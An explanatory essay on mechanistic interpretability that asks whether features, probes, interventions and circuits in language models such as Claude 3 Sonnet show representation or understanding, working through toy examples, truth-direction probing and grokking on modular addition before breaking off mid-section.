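# Whether a model's internal states count as understanding: matter of evidence or choice of words

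## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by correcting the program's errors on one example after another. The designers choose the procedure but do not specify what the network should know about subjects such as grammar or disease, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it has learned. They often report the result in words that people ordinarily use of each other, saying that a network "recognises", "represents" or "understands" something. The use of "understands" is disputed. Some writers think that evidence can answer whether a network understands, some think that the answer depends on how one chooses to use the word, and some think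 that it is partly each. Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, which are networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They found a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge, including text in Japanese, Russian or Greek, or pictures of it. When they forced the pattern far above its normal level, the model described itself as the bridge. They mostly use cautious verbs such as "respond" and "represent", but when discussing a different pattern, tied to programming errors, they refer to "the model's understanding of bugs in code". In its announcement for the general public, Anthropic wrote that Claude is clearly "able to understand and wield a wide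 range of concepts", and based this on what people see when they talk with the model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead take the bridge pattern itself as a sign that the model has acquired a functional analogue of what people call conceptual understanding.

A report like this involves three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the network carries information about the bridge, meaning that someone who looked only at the numbers inside it could tell whether the input concerns the bridge. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall in this sense, though the tree does nothing with it. A stronger claim is that the network has a representation of the bridge. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the network uses because it carries that information, and that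 can be wrong about it. The strongest claim is that the network understands what the bridge is.

Evidence for a weaker claim does not necessarily support a stronger one. The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a mapping between a model's internal states and the outside world does not show that the model represents that world, and that structured internal representations do not settle whether it understands anything in the human sense. *Beyond World Models* (2025) discusses a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the state of the board at each move from the network's internal numbers, and the paper asks whether such an inner model of the game would amount to human-like understanding.

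### Terms for looking inside a network

An *activation* is the set of numbers that a network computes at some internal point while it processes an input. In a real language model, this set contains many numbers and is different for every input. For simplicity, suppose that a toy network computes only two numbers at such a point and produces the activations below for three sentences.

| Input | Activation | Bridge feature | French feature |
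|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence about the bridge | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| French sentence about the bridge | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| French sentence about the weather | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

The first number alone is a poor indicator of a sentence's subject, since it is 3 and 7 for the sentences about the bridge and 4 for the one about the weather. A weighted sum of both numbers works better. Multiplying the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results, gives 5 for both bridge sentences and 0 for the weather sentence. The weights (0.6, 0.8) define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far an activation lies along it. A *feature* is a direction that responds to one recognisable thing. The toy network has another feature, (0.8, −0.6), which responds to French.

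*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the term somewhat differently. It allows features with more complicated shapes than a straight direction, and it requires that a feature be causally relevant to how the model expresses the concept. This report's looser usage leaves open whether the network does anything with the direction, because that is part of what someone claiming a representation has to show.

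A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property off a network's activations. A researcher collects activations for many sentences, labels each sentence "bridge" or "not bridge", and fits the classifier's weights to reproduce the labels. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 with a cut-off at 2.5 would sort the three toy sentences correctly. So would a probe that used only the second number and labeled a sentence "bridge" whenever that number was above zero. The accuracy of these probes therefore doesn't show which combination of numbers, if any, the rest of the network uses. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that high accuracy in real probes shows that the information can be decoded, but that it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later stage.

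With a probe, the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, and it finds the set by itself. Suppose that an SAE for the toy network has learned three directions: the bridge and French directions, plus a third, (−1, 0), which responds to computer code. It would rewrite the activation (7, 1) as 5 parts bridge, 5 parts French and no code, since

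5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1).

During training the SAE tries to keep a sum of two quantities small:

loss = (squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation) + λ × (total strength of the features in use).

The constant λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes total feature strength. For the activation (7, 1), the distance is zero and the total strength is 10, so the loss is 10λ. The distance term pushes the SAE to copy the activation accurately, and the penalty pushes it to use few features. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one piece of text. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the originals, so the method may have missed up to 35 percent.

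Researchers label an SAE's features themselves, after looking at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes published online, objects that such labels can mislead, because when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

To learn whether a feature influences the output, researchers need an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an activation and observing the result. In the toy network, adding 5 units of the bridge feature to the activation of the French sentence about the weather gives (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1), which is the activation of the French sentence about the bridge. If the later stages receive only these two numbers, they will continue the weather report as though it had been about the bridge. *Steering* is the kind of intervention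 that adds or amplifies a feature. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, this model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Barez and colleagues caution that steering may alter several features at once or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route, so they count it as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of how the model works.

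The explanation requires a *circuit*, a set of connected parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Suppose that a later part of the toy network computes 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, doubles the total, and adds the result to the score of "San Francisco" as a possible continuation. The score rises by 10 for both bridge sentences and does not change for the weather sentence. That part, the earlier part that produced the bridge direction, and the connection between them form a small circuit. The circuit also shows that the probe using both numbers found the combination this network uses, and that the probe using only the second number was right by luck.

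Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that favour naming a capital to produce "Austin". A shortcut also runs straight from Dallas to Austin. When Anthropic announced the bridge feature, it acknowledged that its researchers had found the features but not yet the circuits in which they take part.

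### A question of evidence or a choice of words

Someone could establish every fact about the toy example, including every connection in the network, without using the word "understand". What would they add by saying that the network understands what the bridge is?

On one view, the addition is a further empirical claim. A question is empirical here if some possible finding would settle it between people who disagree. Two researchers might agree that understanding what the bridge is requires more than a detector for its name. They might also agree that the bridge feature would have to drive other features, such as those for San Francisco and suspension cables, and that suppressing it should weaken them. If one expects to find these connections and the other does not, an intervention can show which of them is mistaken.

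If the same two researchers had a complete record of the network, including every activation, the outcome of every intervention, and every answer the model would give about the bridge, they could agree on all of it and still disagree about understanding. One might say that the network understands what the bridge is, while the other says that it has a useful internal code for the bridge and that understanding is something else. If neither could propose an experiment that would change the other's mind, their disagreement would be about which words to use.

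In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces this second kind of disagreement with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Nobody in the story is wrong about where the man or the squirrel went. Chalmers adds that a sentence is never verbal or substantive by itself, because the status of a dispute depends on who is having it and what they already agree about. If the people in the story had been unsure whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, they would have had a question of fact to settle. By the same reasoning, "the model understands the Golden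 Gate Bridge" may be an empirical matter for one pair of researchers and a matter of vocabulary for another.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people who argue about AI understanding often disagree more about the criteria than the evidence. Some look only for competent behaviour, while others require a certain organisation of internal states, or a connection between those states and perception and action. Nguyen does not conclude that definitions would settle the dispute, since clarifying a concept cannot by itself determine whether a given system satisfies it.

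The choice of words can also matter. Chalmers's examples include "murder" and "torture", and whether those words apply to an act affects what people do to one another. "Understand" matters too, because people tend to rely on the advice of someone who understands the subject.

Queloz and Beckmann take a middle position. They accept that whether a model understands depends on one's conception of understanding, but deny that this makes the dispute merely verbal. They argue that once someone has fixed a conception, saying that a model understands makes a claim about its internal organisation, which researchers can investigate. They also argue that some conceptions are better choices than others. In their example, a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. She needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments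 are related or is only repeating medical phrases. A conception under which all models understand, or none do, would be useless to her because it wouldn't help her tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones.

Someone who regards the question as verbal can reply that the middle position concedes the point, because evidence decides the question only after a purpose has fixed the sense of "understand". A doctor and a philosopher of mind have different purposes, and measuring the network cannot settle which to adopt. Someone who regards the question as empirical can object that English speakers already mean something by "understand", so there is no need to choose a sense, only to find out whether networks have the property the word already picks out.

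### Three senses of understanding

Much of the argument turns on three senses of the word.

- *Understanding as grasp of connections*: to understand is to register how things in a domain hang together.
- *Understanding as ability*: to understand is to be able to go on correctly in a wide range of circumstances.
- *Understanding as experience*: to understand requires consciousness, whatever else it requires.

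Beckmann and Queloz start their account of understanding with the grasp of connections. The bridge feature impresses them because it connects a Greek sentence, a nickname and a photograph to a single internal state, and they consider making such connections the most basic form of understanding.

The feature is less directly relevant if "understanding" means an ability. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives a mathematical definition of this type, under which an agent understands a subject if it gives satisfactory answers to the questions within some chosen scope. There are usually too many questions to ask them all, so the paper includes a calculation of how many a tester would have to sample. Having something like a bridge feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet this standard.

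*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) notes that debates about language models often assume that understanding requires conscious experience, and rejects that assumption. People who hold it can accept every result about the bridge feature, including the interventions, and still deny that the model understands what the bridge is. Changing their minds would take evidence that the model is conscious or an argument for using the word "understand" differently.

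## How evidence shows that a network represents something

Researchers have four tests for whether a network's internal state is a representation in the sense defined earlier. They train a probe to decode the property from the state, check which inputs activate the state, intervene on it to see whether the output changes as expected, and ask whether it has a function that it can fail to perform.

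### Decoding the property

A probe that works on new sentences shows that the activations carry information about the property. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this precise. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose that half the sentences in a collection are about the Golden Gate Bridge, so that H(Z) is one bit. The probe's average loss on new sentences cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains. If the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a sentence concerns the bridge.

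A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this problem in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with a network that learned to play Othello. Probes read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. But suppose the activations recorded only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that list, even though the network did not represent the board.

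For this reason researchers usually prefer small, simple probes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the network to an adult. If the child can follow the clues, the adult surely can too, but a clue that only a cleverer person could follow may be no use to the adult. A failed probe shows much less than a successful one, because the network may be able to use information that the probe could not extract.

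*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

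| Probe | Parts of speech (% correct) | Random tags (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probes did equally well on real grammar, but the one with a hidden layer did nearly as well on random tags, so its success is little evidence of what ELMo represents. Accuracy could also mislead when comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the gap between their accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

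*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Each tag depends on which word it is, and activations normally carry that information. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt that the network represents the property, but it does not prove that the network lacks it.

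Researchers still use the method, with controls for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, which suggests that they detect more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

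### Checking what activates the state

Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, so they had to work out what it responded to and then check their guess. A feature is specific to the bridge if the bridge reliably comes up in the text when the feature is active, and sensitive to the bridge if the feature is reliably active when the bridge comes up. Beckmann and Queloz point out that sensitivity alone cannot identify what a feature tracks, because a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also be active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up.

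To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the bridge cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature), and they checked some of the ratings by hand. Text that strongly activated the feature matched the description well. Weaker activations also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. These weaker activations help to explain the objection that text which activates the feature usually has nothing to do with the bridge, since they are counted along with the strong ones. Templeton and colleagues do not consider very weak activations especially meaningful, and note that the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Their evidence therefore supports a claim about strong activations only.

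They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, because it is hard to collect texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Vietnamese. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. But an encyclopaedia's opening sentence is about as easy an example as possible, so the check gives little evidence about whether the feature responds to passing allusions.

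Templeton and colleagues used the same kind of test to rule out several guesses about another feature, which was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in ordinary English, so it did not represent typing errors in general. Dividing by zero also activated it, so it was not limited to typing errors in code. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but added that these observations showed only what the feature responds to, and that they would need other experiments to find out whether it affects what the model does.

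### Intervening on the state

Templeton and colleagues looked at texts in which a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet was active and concluded that it represented the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested this interpretation in a conversation where the feature would normally be inactive, by holding it at ten times the highest value they had seen it take. When asked about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge, whereas without the intervention it said that it was an AI and had no physical form. If their interpretation had been wrong, the model might have talked about San Francisco in general, or about the colour orange.

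The experiment shows that the feature can influence the output. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum by itself. An experiment with a feature for addition gave a more exact result. Templeton and colleagues showed the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped this feature to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the program returns the sum of its inputs. The clamped value is also unnaturally high, but the change is much harder to explain as a general disturbance, since it replaced one operation with another and left the rest of the answer coherent.

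Harding's test is stricter. The researcher reduces the information that an activation carries about one property, leaves its information about other properties approximately unchanged, and checks that performance gets worse in the expected way. The toy network from the previous section, which had one feature for the bridge and one for French, shows what this involves. Its activation for the French sentence about the bridge was (7, 1). Taking away 5 units of the bridge feature gives

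(7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3).

The bridge feature falls from 5 to 0 while the French feature stays at 5. If the score for "San Francisco" drops, the loss of the bridge information caused the drop. Replacing the whole activation with (0, 0) would also lower the score, but it would erase the information that the sentence is in French too, so the researcher could not tell which loss lowered the score.

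Harding requires the damage to be of the expected kind because almost any interference can make a network perform worse. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a much higher probability than "are". If researchers remove its information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switches from "is" to "was" instead, they have disturbed something else.

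Sometimes intervening on a state has no effect even though the network uses it. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and a lightning strike at the same time, where preventing only one would not have saved the house. Networks often contain similar redundancy, so a researcher who finds no effect should look for a second source of the same information before concluding that the network doesn't use the state.

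Yetman describes an experiment on the Othello network in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) changed the activations so that a tile belonging to one player counted as the other's. As expected, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. If the board had existed only in the probe, there would be no reason to expect that editing the activations would produce moves that fit the change.

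### Function and error

A state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it, so a correlation alone is not enough to show representation. If the bridge feature is sometimes active for other suspension bridges, one could say that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge with some errors, or that it represents large suspension bridges without error. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker activations, including low confidence that the bridge is present, a graded response to related things, and imperfections in the autoencoder. Only some of these would be errors by the model.

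Many philosophers decide what counts as an error by asking what the state is for. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured this state because it helped toads catch flies. Its function is therefore to respond to such objects, and it is in error when it responds and there are none. Beckmann and Queloz report that Mollo and Millière (2025) extend this reasoning to language models, because training keeps the internal states that help the model and so gives them functions. Goldstein and Levinstein agree. They note that mutations are random while training adjusts a network directly towards lower error, but they think this makes no difference because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

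Harding proposes an experiment for detecting when an activation misrepresents a word. Suppose a language model wrongly rates the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher moves the activation towards the correct label, "noun", while leaving other information unchanged. If the model now rates the sentence as more grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. There would have been no error to correct if the activation had carried no information about parts of speech.

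The same experiment would suit the bridge feature. Researchers would look for a text about another bridge that strongly activates the feature and that the model continues incorrectly, then test whether lowering the feature's activation improves the continuation. Golden Gate Claude, the version of the model that Anthropic let the public talk to, is poorer evidence. Beckmann and Queloz point out that it misapplied the bridge's name to itself, but it did so because engineers had artificially raised the feature's activation. The evidence for the bridge feature is therefore good on specificity and influence, more limited on sensitivity, and mostly indirect on function.

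Yetman thinks that a representation need not meet this last demand. He counts a state as a representation if it carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He offers these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman replies that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A driver who never leaves Toronto's highways can get by with a map that is right only about the highways, while a driver with a perfect map will go the wrong way if he holds his compass backwards. The bridge feature already appears to meet Yetman's conditions.

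### The search for a truth direction

The bridge is an easy case because texts about it are fairly easy to recognise. Researchers have also looked for a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Such a direction would be important for learning what a model believes, but it has been much harder to establish.

Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested the idea on the language model LLaMA. They trained probes on six sets of true and false statements, and the probes seemed to work. But accuracy collapsed on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance, and adding other negated sentences to the training data did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a different feature, one that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not more generally.

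Later work suggests how a probe could do worse than guessing. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found two directions instead of one. The first separates true from false statements in general, and the second depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. The invented numbers below show what happens when a probe learns from affirmative sentences and adds the two readings.

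| Statement | General direction | Direction sensitive to negation | Sum | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +2 | +3 | true |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −2 | −3 | false |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −2 | −1 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +2 | +1 | true |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and misclassifies both negated ones. A probe that used only the general direction would classify all four correctly, but training on affirmative examples does not favor it.

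*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenges the assumption that every language model has a truth direction. But where a model does represent truth distinctly, simple probes are enough to find the direction, and probes trained on plain statements also work on questions paired with answers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the directions differ greatly between layers, appearing in earlier layers for factual tasks and later ones for reasoning tasks. Instructing a model to judge whether statements are correct also changed the directions and how well the probes generalised. These findings make it hard to speak of *the* truth direction of a model without specifying the layer, task and instructions.

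Even a probe that classified every negated statement correctly might be detecting a property other than truth. Friedman and Duede mention "being widely believed by experts" as a property that could match the labels in most collections of statements. To tell the two apart, researchers would need statements that experts get wrong, and would have to know the correct answers themselves. Interventions are of limited help, because a model could base its answers on expert opinion instead of truth. Friedman and Duede cite work by Marks and Tegmark (2024) in which intervening on the internal states of large models changed whether they treated a statement as true or false. This is good evidence that the models use those states, but it doesn't settle which of the two properties the states represent.

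### Correlation and aboutness

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that the states are about anything, using an argument that Beckmann and Queloz set out. A language model learns to predict texts produced by a complicated process that involves real bridges and the people who write about them. To predict these texts efficiently, the model has to compress them, which requires internal variables that correlate with variables in the process. Any good predictor will therefore contain something that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge, and finding it doesn't show that the model has a state *about* the bridge.

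Beckmann and Queloz reply that steering shows the feature to be more than a passive correlate, because the model uses it to generate its output. This answers only part of the objection. Changing a variable that a predictor uses will change its predictions, so the sceptic also expects steering to work. Interventions can show that the model uses a feature, but they do not by themselves show that the feature represents something rather than merely correlating with it.

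Function gives a better answer. If training kept the bridge feature because tracking the bridge improved the model's predictions, then that improvement explains how the feature came to have the function of tracking the bridge. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a model may represent the world in order to predict the next word. They add that the opposite view would also cast doubt on human cognition. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, but people do not usually conclude from this that human brains represent nothing.

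The sceptic can still ask whether the feature is about the bridge or only about talk of the bridge, since the two go together in text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a state can represent something through a long causal chain. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes the activations. A state can even represent something that doesn't cause it. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, though a drop in air pressure causes both. The bridge feature also responds to photographs, which is evidence that it isn't only about talk of the bridge. A photograph and a Greek sentence have no words in common, and the obvious thing that connects them is the bridge.

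Relations between states provide further evidence. Yetman recounts an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a language model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three likeliest answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the codes and names were randomly mismatched. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, which made every pairing unfamiliar but preserved the relations between colours, the model scored 36 percent. It is unlikely to have memorised the rotated pairs, so it was probably using the relations. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results as evidence for theories that require a representation to mirror the structure of what it represents. They concede that different things can share a structure, so structure alone cannot determine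 which of them a state represents.

### From representation to understanding

Evidence could refute the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations of the bridge feature on many unrelated texts would count against it. Removing the feature without changing the model's answers about the bridge would also count against it, unless a second source of the information explained the result. The claim that the early probes had found LLaMA's representation of truth could be refuted in the same way, and results on negated sentences gave strong evidence against it.

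Deciding whether a network represents something also involves some choice of words. Harding says that how much evidence we should require before calling a state a representation depends on what we want to explain. Yetman would count a state that met all his conditions as a representation even if it could never misrepresent anything. Someone who insisted on the possibility of error could disagree with him about the label while agreeing about every experiment on the network. The label also depends on which variables researchers choose to describe the activations.

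Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations amount to concepts, beliefs or understanding. Friedman and Duede distinguish belief from acceptance. A person can accept a statement for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story while preparing the defence. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief follows the evidence and stays the same across situations. Both can guide what someone says, so a probe that detects what a model treats as true may not distinguish them. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers would have to observe the model's behaviour as the stakes and the evidence change. Passing the four tests may not show understanding either, because none of them requires the bridge feature to influence features for San Francisco or suspension cables. A model could pass them all without representing how the bridge is related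 to either.

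## What is added to get from representation to understanding

Suppose that researchers have shown beyond doubt that Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Nothing in their experiments mentions understanding, so to conclude that the model understands what the bridge is, they also need a premise about what understanding consists in. Beckmann and Queloz supply one, and their argument has this form:

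1. To understand something, in at least one sense of the word, is to grasp how things are connected.
2. The network has internal states that connect things in that way.
3. Therefore the network understands, in that sense.

Probes and interventions can support only the second step, because the first comes from philosophy. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness will reject the first step, while someone who distrusts sparse autoencoders may reject only the second. Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional analogue of human understanding, meaning that the internal structures serve similar functions but may differ in other ways.

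### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's mention of a kind of understanding that consists in "seeing connections", though Wittgenstein himself refused to treat understanding as an inner process. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, according to what the network connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing, and features are the mechanism that does this. Language models also adjust features to their context. Their attention layers carry information from one word to another, so that "bank" near "water", "mud" and "fish" comes to mean a riverbank. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers then process each word separately. They can combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the bridge feature, or activate features that belong to a concept, as "cat" activates "mammal" and "furriness". Beckmann and Queloz consider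 activating these related features important because many philosophers hold that having a concept means mastering its links to others, as having the concept of a bachelor requires connecting it to being unmarried.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. The MLP layers do most of this work too. In an idealised example, an MLP layer receives the bridge feature and adds

0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss".

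Beckmann and Queloz made up these numbers, but they cite intervention studies which found that models recall facts mainly in their MLP layers. Facts stored this way stay fixed after training. Their example for a changing state of affairs is the network that learned to play Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) left a quarter of the game tree out of its training data, and it still made legal moves there, so it had not simply memorised games. They also compared a network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. The first network's predicted moves depended only on the squares that made them legal, while the second's also depended on distant squares. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the second network treats the board as a system.

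A sceptic could compare the Othello network to a climate simulation. A meteorologist can find jet streams in the simulation's output even if no variable stands for them, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. First, simple probes can read the board from the network's activations if researchers look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so their arrangement resembles the board. Third, editing the representation changes the network's moves. The third reply does not distinguish the network from the simulation, because shifting a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. The second is tentative, since Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network uses the arrangement, so their case depends mostly on the first.

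*Principled understanding* connects many facts under one rule, and its mechanism is a circuit that carries out the rule. The main example is a small network that learned modular addition.

### Grokking and modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*,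 after Robert Heinlein's invented word for deep understanding.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It places the numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For inputs a and b, each possible answer c gets a score of roughly

score(c) = sum over a few values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Here p is the modulus, 113, and k is the number of times that the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gave some of them more weight than others. When p is prime, as 113 is, each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, which means that c is the right answer.

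A smaller clock shows the scores. With p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 9, which wraps round to 2. Using k = 1 and k = 2 gives:

| Possible answer c | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

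With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score only 0.38 more than its neighbours. Adding the second cosine raises the difference to 1.60. The extra cosines matter much more on the 113-hour clock, where the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998 with k = 1 alone. With the network's five values of k, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

To get these scores, the network looks up the sine and cosine of each input and combines them using identities from trigonometry, such as

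cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p.

It doesn't add 55 and 71 to get 126 and then subtract 113. The rotation lands on 13 by itself.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing everything else improved it, reducing the loss by 70 percent. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes the circles as established and examines how training produces them.

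Knowing the circuit also allowed Nanda and colleagues to track how it formed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised answers. The circuit then formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly only after that, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit functionally meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true geometric facts, unifies many sums under one principle, replaces a long list with something compact, and gives correct answers in new cases. They add that it has features associated with justification, since its scope is wide, the network uses it consistently, and the penalty on large weights favours simplicity.

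The most doubtful condition is that the circuit contains explanatory connections. Nanda and colleagues use the trigonometric identities to explain why the network succeeds, but the network only computes in accordance with them. A pocket calculator also computes in accordance with the laws of arithmetic, and few people would say it understands them. One could reply that the network learned its rule from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's rule into it. But then understanding depends partly on a system's history, which the first step of the argument doesn't include.

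### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Networks with an ordinary attention layer tended to use the method just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so it no longer depended on the inputs, they found a different method, the Pizza.

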